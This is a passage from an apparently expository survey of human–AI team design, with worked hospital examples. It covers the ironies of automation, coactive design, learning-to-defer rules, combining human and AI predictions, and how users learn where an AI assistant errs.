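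Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct himself. After months of watching an automatic controller, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. He also knows less about the plant's current state. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual to control.

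Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so the system needs an alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the machine is used because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has to judge whether those decisions are acceptable without being able to make them as well himself.

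The doctor on the ward has hours to think, so she doesn't face the pilot's problem of regaining control within seconds. But if the classifier decides about all routine patients and passes her only the difficult ones, she no longer sees the ordinary cases from which she learned to recognize a difficult one. Bainbridge worried that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Similarly, a doctor who trained before the classifier arrived can draw on thousands of her own decisions, while her successor may have made very few.

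Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, practise on a simulator. On the ward, the doctor could decide about a random tenth of routine patients without seeing the classifier's advice, which would also show how well she still decides on her own. Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a gradual decline in a machine's performance is hard to notice. Versions of Fitts's list count the same gradual decline under strain as an advantage in people. If the classifier stops receiving blood results, it should display an error, because a plausible percentage calculated without them would be much more dangerous.

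All this costs money. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. A hospital that has bought a classifier to save doctors' time may still have to pay to train them.

### The work that remains also changes

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the idea of allocating work by sorting tasks into one list for people and another for machines. ("MABA-MABA" abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that one can't hand a task to a machine and leave everything else as it was, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. This objection goes further than Bainbridge's points, all of which a hospital could accept while still allocating tasks from two lists and adding some training.

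Once the classifier reads the record, nurses on the ward may start writing notes with the classifier in mind. The doctor may ask patients fewer questions about matters it seems to cover, and the consultant may plan next month's places around its predictions. A list of who does what would not show these changes. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* raises a similar possibility about aircraft, that problems with cockpit automation come from breakdowns in coordination between the crew and the machine, although people usually blame either excessive automation or human error.

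Dekker and Woods disagree with Parasuraman and colleagues less than it first seems, since both start from the premise that automation changes human activity and doesn't merely replace it. Parasuraman and colleagues think a designer can anticipate the changes well enough to choose a level of automation for each stage. Dekker and Woods think the more pressing question is how to make people and automation "get along together". Their objection seems right about any list that the hospital draws up once and never revisits. But somebody still has to decide whether the program may book a place, and the objection is weaker against a designer who sets a level, watches how the ward adapts and then changes it.

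The lists also go out of date. Most people would now give several of the entries in Fitts's left-hand column to machines, or at least hesitate over them. Computers store and retrieve far more than anyone can remember, and classifiers are built to recognise patterns. Even judgement no longer clearly belongs in that column, since AI systems alone did clearly better than people alone on the decision tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' follow-up review of generative AI. Fitts's list took decades to become this outdated, but a single update to the classifier could make a hospital's own list wrong.

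This is an even greater problem with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with tools and often work from written plans. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, point out that roles and plans can stay in a team's files while their significance changes. An agent may keep following a division of labour that everyone else has dropped without saying so. Their framework draws on two studies of teams and their own experience with agents, and nobody has yet tested it prospectively.

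### Coactive design

If tasks can't simply be moved between columns, a designer needs a way to describe how people and machines help each other within a task. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) provides one for people and robots. It starts from *interdependence*, the relationships that team members rely on to manage what each lacks or could do better with help. Some of these relationships are "hard", meaning that the work can't go ahead without them, as when a robot can't lift an object alone. Others are "soft", meaning that they are helpful but not essential, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mostly in how well they manage the soft relationships.

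The designer breaks the job into subtasks and lists what each one requires, such as knowledge or a skill. For each subtask, she then names a team member to perform it, treats the others as possible supporters, and gives every member a colour.

| Colour | For the performer | For a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
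| Orange | Can contribute, but not enough | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

She repeats this with a different performer to see what other arrangements are possible. Then she chooses which relationships to support and works out what each one demands under three headings:

- *Observability*: members can see the relevant parts of one another's status and of what the others know about the task and its surroundings.
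- *Predictability*: members act predictably enough for the others to rely on it when they plan their own actions.
- *Directability*: members can influence one another's behaviour, by a command or by something milder such as a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply in both directions, so the system may also need information about what the doctor is doing. The aim is to have enough of each for the chosen relationships, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

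Johnson and colleagues illustrate the derivation with a robot that can avoid obstacles but sometimes can't tell whether it could drive over one. A person can help, but she has to see the obstacle (observability), her answer has to change what the robot does (directability), and the robot has to reliably ask before it proceeds (predictability). The robot's designer met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

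The same procedure, applied to the ward, might produce the following table. The assessments are invented, and O, P and D mark what has to be observable, predictable and directable.

| Subtask | Performer | Possible support | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect results from the record | Classifier: yellow, may miss late results | Doctor: yellow. Nurse: red | O: the doctor sees how recent the results are. P: she knows when the record updates. D: she can run the classifier again |
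| Find out whether the patient takes his medicines | Nurse: yellow, since patients may not tell her | Doctor: yellow. Classifier: red | O: the doctor sees the answer. P: she knows when the nurse will have asked. D: she can ask the nurse to check |
| Estimate the risk | Classifier: yellow | Doctor: yellow. Nurse: yellow | O: staff see whether the estimate takes medicines into account. P: they know which patients it tends to misjudge. D: they can correct a wrong input |
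| Decide about the place | Doctor: yellow | Nurse: yellow. Classifier: yellow | O: the nurse sees the proposed decision. P: she knows how long she has to object. D: she can ask for a review |
| Find out why a patient came back | Nurse: orange, can interview the patient but not settle the medical cause | Doctor: orange. Classifier: red | O: the doctor sees the nurse's notes. P: the nurse knows when the doctor will look at them. D: either can report a fault in the classifier |

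Under Fitts's list, the classifier alone would be responsible for the risk estimate. In this table the classifier still makes the estimate, but the nurse can make it more reliable, and the last column shows what she would need to do so. A free-text note about medicines in the patient's file isn't enough if the classifier ignores it and the doctor reads it only after deciding. A box that the nurse must complete before the classifier runs would work better, provided the classifier or the doctor uses the answer.

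However, the box creates a new dependency, because nobody can decide until the nurse has filled it in. Johnson and colleagues expect this. A guide dog helps a blind person find a way along the street, but the person then has to control where the dog goes. The designer therefore has to return to the table after each solution.

### Did it work for robots?

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot remotely. The robot had to walk over rough ground, drive a vehicle, and attach a hose to a tap and turn the tap on. The organisers limited the flow of data to encourage teams to make their robots autonomous. Johnson's team accepted the penalty for communicating more and designed for cooperation between robot and operator. It won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up.

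The people who devised the method were also on the winning team, and no rival used the same robot software without the method, so we can't tell from the score how much the method helped and how much was due to the team's other skills, such as making a robot walk. The details of the hose task are more informative. The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This kept failing because, as the interdependence table showed, the robot couldn't check its own grasp and the recording gave the operator no chance to check it either.

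The team then let the operator step through the sequence and preview each movement, but a failure still meant starting again. In the final version, she could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team ran 50 such sequences during the five hose attempts, and the operator intervened in half of them. Eight of the 50 failed, and the team recovered from all eight, which would not have been possible with full automation.

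A ward has more members. With three people and two AI systems, trying each of the five as performer and the other four as supporters takes 25 assessments per subtask, or 125 for a table of five rows. Johnson and colleagues don't directly address the extra effort of working jointly, including the time a nurse spends completing boxes. A hospital would have to concentrate on the few subtasks where help matters most. Their table accommodates changes in ability better than Fitts's list, since they expect designers to revise it as the system develops. After an update, someone can reassess the classifier's colours and check which relationships the change affects.

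### Responsibility and the right to override

A division of work also settles what members are allowed to do. Johnson and colleagues count the authority to permit or forbid an action as a source of interdependence, alongside a lack of ability. The nurse, for example, might be able to cancel a booking but still need the doctor's permission.

A job is a poor one if it carries responsibility without the means to exercise it. Bainbridge describes the monitoring operator's work as "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities that the responsibility requires. If the hospital makes the doctor answerable for each decision about a place, it should also give her what she needs to overrule the classifier. In the terms of coactive design, she has to see the recommendation and the facts behind it, know how long she has before it takes effect, and be able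 to change it. An override button only lets her change it. Bainbridge also argues that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. This is hard to achieve with a neural network, and few hospitals could do it today.

People also need to know who is currently doing what. Bainbridge cites research showing that when they don't, the same problems arise as in a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility. She also quotes a 1972 observation that operators left most of the work to the computer when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. If doctors behave the same way, they will use the override most when they have the least time to think.

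The consultant also decides how many places the ward has. If the classifier offers places only to patients above a risk threshold, that decision sets the threshold and so affects every recommendation. When a patient just below the threshold goes home and deteriorates, the doctor has signed a decision that depended on where the consultant set it. The division of work should record who may change the threshold as well as who may override it for one patient.

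The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the ten-point scale's suggestion that more automation means less human control. In his scheme, as Tong describes it, the two are separate dimensions, and a good design has a lot of both. A digital camera, for example, adjusts focus and exposure automatically while the photographer keeps detailed control over the picture. Shneiderman would also rather call AI systems powerful tools than teammates, partly to keep it clear that people are responsible. The camera is a favourable example, though, because a photographer sees the result at once and can take another picture, whereas the doctor learns how her decision turned out weeks later, if she ever does. High automation and high control are easiest to combine when mistakes are quickly visible and easy to reverse. Where they aren't, the designer has to add checks before the action, such as the nurse's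 chance to object, and these slow the work down.

### Kinds of team

The classification by Hughes and Habli covers features of a team that even a careful division of subtasks leaves out. Besides patterns of dependence and communication, these include the type of roles and the leadership. Roles are "functional" if only certain members have the expertise for them, and "divisional" if everyone could do every part. A nurse and a doctor who could do each other's share can step in when the other is away, but if only the classifier can calculate the risk, the ward needs a plan for when it breaks down. Leadership may belong to one member, rotate, be spread across several members at once, or come from a manager outside the team.

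Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experiments into groups by combining these features. Five types had at least three studies each: AI Assistant, Ad-hoc Dependency, Ad-hoc Forced Dependency, Paired Equanimity and Group Equanimity. Eight experiments matched no other. One of the two researchers did the coding alone, so the boundaries between the types are provisional. Still, the variety is a good reason not to assume that a division of work that succeeded in one "human-AI team" will succeed in another.

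The AI system also advised people far more often than it managed them, in 32 experiments compared with two, while people had a managing role in 20 and an advisory one in four. A hospital that wants a program to make recommendations therefore has a fair amount of research to consult, but it would find very little on programs that assign patients to doctors or tell a nurse whom to call next.

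## Deciding case by case who decides

Deferral means choosing a member of the team separately for each patient, whereas a fixed division of work assigns every patient of a certain kind to the same member.

The simplest deferral rules depend only on the classifier's confidence. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) show why this can be a mistake. Suppose a program is bad at detecting melanomas that have no pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patients would be better off with the program's uncertain answer. The rule should therefore compare the program's chance of being right with the doctor's. Madras and colleagues called training such rules *learning to defer*.

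### Deriving the rule

Say that a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. For a patient with data *x*, let *a(x)* be the probability that the classifier is right and *p(x)* the probability that the doctor is right. Let *c(x)* be the cost of asking her, in the same units, so that a cost of 0.05 makes asking her as undesirable as an extra 5% chance of a mistake. If the classifier decides, the expected cost is 1 − *a(x)*. If the doctor decides, it is 1 − *p(x)* + *c(x)*. Asking her is therefore cheaper when

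*p(x)* − *c(x)* > *a(x)*

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) study a classifier that can hand a case to a human expert, and the rule that it should do so whenever the expert is more likely to be right. They prove that no other rule based on the same data makes fewer errors, as long as consulting the expert carries no penalty and the classifier always gives the most probable answer.

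Here is an invented example with three groups of patients.

| Patients | Share of cases | Classifier is right | Doctor is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine operation | 60% | 90% | 80% | Classifier |
| Heart failure | 30% | 70% | 80% | Doctor |
| Several chronic illnesses | 10% | 50% | 75% | Doctor |

The accuracy of each arrangement is an average weighted by the size of the groups:

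- Classifier alone: 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 80.0%
- Doctor alone: 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 75 = 79.5%
- Ideal deferral: 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 75 = 85.5%

The doctor and the classifier are almost equally accurate overall. With deferral, the doctor sees only 40% of the patients, and accuracy is 5.5 percentage points higher than the better of the two achieves alone.

Now suppose that asking her is justified only if it improves accuracy by more than 12 points. Her 10-point improvement on heart failure is no longer enough, but her 25-point improvement on chronic illness is. The rule then sends her only the patients with chronic illnesses, and accuracy is 82.5%. If she instead has time for only 20 patients in every 100, she should take all ten with chronic illnesses and ten of those with heart failure, which gives 83.5%.

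Even 85.5% is only the best result for a rule that uses no information about a patient except the group. If the doctor's and classifier's errors were independent within each group, at least one of them would be right for almost 96% of patients. Campagner and colleagues' correction conditions test afterwards whether a team sided with whichever member was correct, but a deferral rule has to choose before the doctor answers.

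### Learning the rule from past decisions

A real hospital doesn't know *a(x)* or *p(x)* and has to estimate them from past cases. For each case it needs the patient's data, the doctor's decision and the right answer.

Madras and colleagues train the classifier and the rule for passing cases to a person to minimise the errors of the whole system. The loss on each case is the classifier's if it decides and the person's if it passes the case on. An older method, rejection learning, instead adds a fixed penalty for every case the classifier passes on. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. Rejection learning therefore works well for the few doctors who are equally reliable with all patients.

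The comparison also affects fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased classifier should pass fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. Madras and colleagues simulated biased or inconsistent decision-makers and found that learning to defer could make the whole system more accurate and less biased.

Mozannar and Sontag's method makes the rule easier to train. A choice between deciding and deferring is all-or-nothing, which is awkward for the usual training methods, since these work by making many small adjustments. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The program gives a score to each answer, including "defer", and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss for one past case is

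−log(share of the right answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

The first term raises the score of the right answer. The second raises the score of "defer", but only on cases where the person was right. In the heart failure group, the loss is smallest when the classifier's preferred answer has a share of 0.39, the other answer 0.17 and "defer" 0.44. "Defer" has the largest share, so the patient goes to the doctor. For routine operations the shares are 0.50, 0.06 and 0.44, so the classifier decides. Training has in effect divided both *a(x)* and *p(x)* by 1 + *p(x)*, so the larger of the two stays larger.

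One could also train the classifier by itself, estimate how often the doctor is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. In their example, a doctor makes no mistakes on the larger of two groups. A simple classifier trained on everyone fits both groups badly. If it is trained together with the rule, it can be fitted to the smaller group while the doctor handles the rest. But the hospital can't safely use such a classifier alone when the doctor is away.

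The doctor may also have information that isn't in *x*. A learned rule can account for doctors doing better than the classifier on heart failure, but it can't account for this patient having told the nurse he stopped taking his medicines. Finding the best rule can be hard even without this problem. Campagner and colleagues cite a result by De Toni and colleagues that achieving complementarity through deferral is, in general, computationally infeasible.

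### Several experts, few records and tired people

With several experts, the rule has to choose whom to ask as well as whether to ask. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers extended the training losses from one expert to many. Even with one expert, many of these losses did not guarantee that training would find an error-free rule of the permitted kind if one existed.

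Training a program to route cases among several experts usually requires every expert to answer every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids most of these queries. For each case, the method picks one expert at random and is more likely to ask for an answer when the routing rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. The experts in this research may be other AI models, but the saving would matter even more if each query took a consultant's time.

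*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a handful of each expert's past decisions to train a model that predicts when that expert would be right on other cases. A deferral rule trained with these predictions in place of the missing records did nearly as well as one trained on complete records, even for experts it hadn't encountered in training. However, the experts were artificial, and each was always right about certain categories of image. Real doctors' strengths are presumably less clear-cut and harder to infer from a few decisions.

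Which experts are available also changes over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method that updates the deferral rule as cases arrive. One experiment used three simulated experts, created by adding errors to people's labels for photographs so that each expert was good at only four of ten categories. The rule learned to send images to the more suitable experts.

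*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) already dealt with experts' limited capacity. Newer work also allows for how the workload affects the person. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. Their simulated experts improve as they warm up and then tire. One starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. Each case the program sends to an expert adds to the expert's workload, so asking for help now can make the expert less accurate later. The program therefore learns to plan over a whole session, while keeping the number of cases the expert receives between a lower and an upper limit.

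*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) doesn't assume any particular pattern of fatigue. It cites a workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's rule replaces *p(x)* with a probability that changes over time, estimated from whether the person's recent answers were right.

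The system can observe how well a doctor is performing only on cases it has passed to her. If it stops asking her after a few mistakes, it gets no new evidence when her performance recovers and has to rely on patterns from its training. Hospitals also often learn the right answer only weeks later. Mou and colleagues tested their method with late and missing feedback, and it beat standard deferral in their experiments. However, like Zhang and colleagues, they simulated the experts.

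### Keeping both judgements

Deferral saves labour because only one team member decides each case, but it discards anything the other could have contributed. Teams can use both members' contributions in several ways.

The AI system could offer a short list of answers and let the person choose from it. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2024) analyses a program that narrows *n* options to *k*. If *k* is 1, the program decides alone, and if *k* equals *n*, the person does. Under several models of how the person and the program make mistakes, the best *k* lies in between, even when the two are equally accurate.

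As an invented example, suppose a patient has four possible destinations after discharge, and the doctor and the program would each choose the right one 80% of the time. The program instead narrows the list to two, which include the right one 94% of the time. If the doctor picks it in 90% of those cases, the team is right in 0.94 × 0.90 = 84.6% of all cases. The program has removed some wrong options she might have chosen, and she has corrected some of its mistakes about which option is best. This benefit depends on her judging the options for herself. Donahue and colleagues find that the team always does worse if she is anchored on the order in which the program presents them.

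*Conformal prediction* is a common way to make such lists, and Campagner and colleagues mention it in connection with work by Straitouri and colleagues. It uses past cases to make each list long enough that, on average, a chosen share of lists (say 95%) contain the right answer. Difficult cases get longer lists. On a yes-or-no question this amounts to deferral, because a list with one answer settles the case and a list with both leaves it to the person.

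*Bayesian combination* merges the two judgements mathematically. Steyvers and colleagues (2022) developed a Bayesian framework for combining human and AI predictions. The simplest version multiplies odds. Suppose a patient is equally likely to return or not before anyone examines the record. The doctor then puts the probability of return at 80% (odds of 4 to 1), and the classifier puts it at 70% (odds of 7 to 3). If their judgements are independent given the true outcome, the combined odds are 28 to 3, or about 90%. If the classifier had instead given 10%, the combined odds would be 4 to 9, or about 31%. The combined prediction would then be that the patient won't return, because the classifier was more confident than the doctor.

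This uses more information than deferral, but both members have to judge every case. The 90% is also too high if both read the same record and are misled by the same gap in it. A fuller model can estimate such overlap from past cases. Campagner and colleagues object that Bayesian models often make strong assumptions, for example that certain quantities follow a normal distribution, and offer less guidance when those assumptions don't hold.

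The team can also leave the decision to the person and tell her who is likelier to be right. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, did this for a task in which people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People's confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy, so Ma and colleagues estimated it in another way:

1. Each participant made predictions about a small number of people.
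2. A program inferred rules that would reproduce those predictions.
3. The participant corrected the rules to fit how they actually decided.
4. For each new case, the program applied the rules to similar cases with known answers and counted how often they were right, giving closer cases more weight.

Ma and colleagues then tried three ways of using the estimate. The first showed how likely the person and the AI system each were to be right. The second asked the person to decide before seeing the system's recommendation whenever the person was more likely to be right. The third withheld the recommendation in those cases and showed only an explanation. In an experiment with 293 people, all three methods led people to rely on the AI system more appropriately than showing its confidence alone did, especially when its recommendation was wrong. The teams also became more accurate.

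In a related experiment on risk assessment before trial, Noti and Chen (2023) tested a program that took the person's first estimate and showed the algorithm's score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate. People did better with this program than when they always saw the score. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), which discusses both experiments, describes the approach as allocating information instead of authority. The person still makes every decision, but the program influences it by choosing what she sees. Ma and colleagues deliberately use anchoring to steer people towards the AI system when it is likelier to be right. If the estimate of who is likelier to be right is wrong, this steers people towards a mistake.

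### Why two good probabilities aren't enough

It would be much easier if the hospital could skip all this estimation and simply follow whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no rule of this type is safe. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and each of two or more members gives a probability of "yes".
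- Every member is *calibrated*. Among all the cases to which a member gives 60%, for example, the answer is "yes" in exactly 60%.
- A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a final "yes" or "no". It uses nothing else about the case and involves no chance.
- What counts is the share of final answers that are right.

Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member. They call it *non-collaborative* if it follows the same member whenever nobody gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If that member says exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same answer.) They prove that every reliable rule is non-collaborative. So any rule that makes real use of several members' probabilities will be less accurate than every member in some setting.

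This example uses the construction from their proof. A ward has 100 patients of three types, A, B and C. The doctor can't distinguish A from B, and the classifier can't distinguish A from C.

| Type | Patients | Will they return? | Doctor's probability | Classifier's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| B | 10 | No | 60% | 0% |
| C | 75 | No | 0% | 17% |

Both members are calibrated. The doctor gives 25 patients a 60% chance of returning, and 15 of them return. The classifier gives 90 patients a 17% chance, and the same 15 return. The doctor predicts that A and B will return, so she is correct for 90 patients, while the classifier predicts that nobody will, so it is correct for 85.

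On type A, the classifier gives "no" a probability of about 83%, and the doctor is 60% sure of "yes". Following the more confident member gives the wrong answer for all 15 and the right answer for the other 85. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result. In a second ward, the roles are reversed. Over both wards, the doctor and the classifier are each right 87.5% of the time, but the rule is right only 85% of the time.

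In this example, a hospital that had recorded both probabilities alongside the outcomes could predict every patient's outcome correctly, because the pair 60% and 17% occurs only for patients who return. Calibration helps the hospital judge how far to trust each member separately, but not what a particular disagreement between them means.

The theorem covers rules that use every member's probability for each case, so it is stronger than Campagner and colleagues' description of it as a limit on rules that use only overall accuracy. But it is a worst-case result. Averaging may still work well on a given ward, though calibration alone can't guarantee it.

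There are several ways around the theorem. Learning to defer avoids it by using the patient's data and records of how both members performed, and a Bayesian model can too if past cases show how their errors are related. Independence also helps. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent jurors who are each right more often than not does better than one juror, but a doctor and a classifier that read the same record are unlikely to be independent. A rule may also follow one member except when another is completely certain, not just 95% sure, because a calibrated member who gives 0% or 100% is never wrong. Finally, the theorem applies only when answers are scored as right or wrong. If the team reports a probability and is scored by squared error, averaging never does worse than the least accurate member. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two answers.

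### What changes when people see only the deferred cases

All these calculations assume that the doctor's accuracy on a patient doesn't depend on how the patient reached her. Experiments have now tested this assumption.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first examined which cases three standard deferral methods hand to a person. In a set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. Deferring these scans is sensible because the program has seen few examples of them, but it gives the person an unusual mixture of cases.

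Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Each person saw 150 images that one of these methods had deferred. People who saw mostly one class, whether smooth or not smooth, were less accurate on that class than people who saw a more balanced set. This is surprising, since one might expect them to miss the rare class, as airport screeners miss rare dangerous objects. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people grow suspicious when the same answer keeps coming up, like students who doubt a long run of "B" in a multiple-choice test. That explanation comes from exploratory analysis, and radiologists who know how common a disease is may not react the same way.

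In the three-group example, deferral adds 5.5 points to the team's accuracy and deferred patients are 40% of cases, so the doctor's accuracy on those patients would have to fall by almost 14 percentage points to cancel the benefit. A drop of 11 points, as large as the morning's fall in specificity among the radiologists, would leave the team at 81.1%, barely ahead of the classifier alone. But deferral can also have good effects on people. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and satisfied when working on deferred cases than on randomly chosen ones.

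The handover itself can also influence the decision. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each assessed nine written cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, a program gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half the clinicians saw every prediction. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead, nearly all of which were wrong.

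For the conditions with misleading predictions, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the prediction. Withholding the prediction restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message, particularly those who had never used AI in their practice, failed to treat a condition that needed treatment significantly more often than clinicians working without AI.

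After the first three cases, and before seeing any predictions, these clinicians had to confirm that the message didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. Some may still have taken it that way, perhaps because the program showed predictions for the patient's other conditions. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports a better outcome on wildlife conservation data, where people became more accurate when they knew that the AI system had deferred but didn't see its prediction. That system showed either its whole answer or nothing, so people had no partial answer to draw conclusions from.

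Sometimes a handover is informative. If a collapsed lung is as common in new scans as in Pesenti and colleagues' training images, the deferral rates they found imply that 12 to 15% of deferred scans show one, compared with about 3% of all scans. A radiologist who took deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong would conclude the opposite of what these rates imply. The hospital could tell her how often each condition occurs among the cases she receives, and update the figures when the deferral rule changes.

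It could also send her some routine patients, which would make her mix of cases less unusual and give her the kind of practice Bainbridge recommended. In the three-group example, sending her ten of the sixty would lower the team's accuracy by one percentage point, because she gets 80% of them right and the classifier gets 90%.

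## How users learn where a system fails, and what an update does to that knowledge

A hospital that trains a deferral rule can use thousands of recorded cases to find where its classifier fails, but a doctor who decides about every patient herself has to learn this from the patients she happens to see, often without finding out whether the classifier was right about them. The clearest experiments on how people learn where a system fails use tasks much simpler than medicine, because an experimenter has to know the true error boundary to tell whether anyone has learned it.

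### An assembly line with an unreliable assistant

Bansal and colleagues used an online game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI system called Marvin recommends an answer. The player either accepts it or presses "compute", which always gives the right answer. The game then shows the result and pays as follows.

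| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Gain 4 cents | Lose 16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

The game assigns defects to objects at random, so players can't learn to spot them by inspection. The only thing they can learn is when Marvin is wrong. This separates knowledge of the AI system from skill at the task, which clinical studies can't easily do. An important difference from a real ward is that a doctor can sometimes see for herself that a recommendation makes no sense.

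Let *p* be the probability that Marvin is right about an object. On average, accepting his answer earns

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents

This is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.8. Marvin was right about 80% of objects overall, so a player who accepted everything would earn nothing on average, and so would one who computed everything. A player who knew the error boundary perfectly would accept the 80 correct recommendations in every 100 and earn $3.20. Players can therefore make money on average only if they have a good mental model of when Marvin is wrong.

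The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which left about 19 per version. This cut probably also removed some people who tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well the average player learned.

### One worker's guesses

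In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker accepted his answer for a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and learned to compute for small red circles. This rule was too narrow, so she kept losing money on small blue circles until she learned to compute for those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she treated all small circles alike and made no more errors. Most of her errors came before round 45.

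A guess can also be too broad. A player who decides that Marvin fails on all small objects will compute for small squares, where Marvin's advice is good. In this game, an object that a broad guess wrongly includes costs the player only the 4 cents they could have earned, while one that a narrow guess leaves out costs 16, so it is better to be suspicious at first. But an overly broad guess can be harder to correct outside the game. A doctor who overrules the classifier for all young patients mostly sees the results of her own decisions and gets little evidence that its advice was good.

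Players as a group also earned closer to the maximum possible with practice. In a further check described in Bansal's doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), players wrote down when they thought Marvin was wrong. The researchers graded these descriptions without looking at the players' scores. Players with correct descriptions earned the most, followed by those with partly correct ones, and players who were wrong or unsure earned the least. A good mental model probably did help, although attentive players would also tend both to describe Marvin's errors correctly and to earn more.

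### Which boundaries people can learn

Bansal and colleagues expected simple error boundaries to be easier to learn. They compared a Marvin that failed on objects that were, for example, red and square with one that failed on objects that were either red and square or small and circular. Players earned more with the first. But they also did better when the single condition required three features instead of two. The difficulty seems to come from having several separate exceptions to discover, so a boundary that takes longer to describe isn't necessarily harder to learn.

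Players also scored lower when the objects had more visible features. A player who suspects that two features together cause the errors has three pairs to consider when there are three features, and fifteen when there are six. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers weigh the accuracy gained from each extra feature against the harm it does to users' mental models. This advice is harder to follow in a hospital than in a game, because a developer can remove blood pressure from the classifier, but the doctor will still see the patient's blood pressure and may still suspect that it explains the errors.

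The last comparison varied how random Marvin's errors were. In the simplest version, Marvin was always wrong inside the boundary and always right outside it. In other versions, Marvin was sometimes right inside the boundary, and in one of these it also made occasional errors outside. The right-hand columns of the table give the result of the formula above for each version.

| Errors inside the boundary | Errors outside it | Average from accepting inside | Average from accepting outside |
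|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In all four versions, the best strategy is to accept outside the boundary and compute inside it. In the first three, the share of workers who chose the best action rose as the game went on, though randomness made Marvin harder to trust. In the fourth, it stayed near 50%. Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that people struggle to learn a boundary when errors occur on both sides of it.

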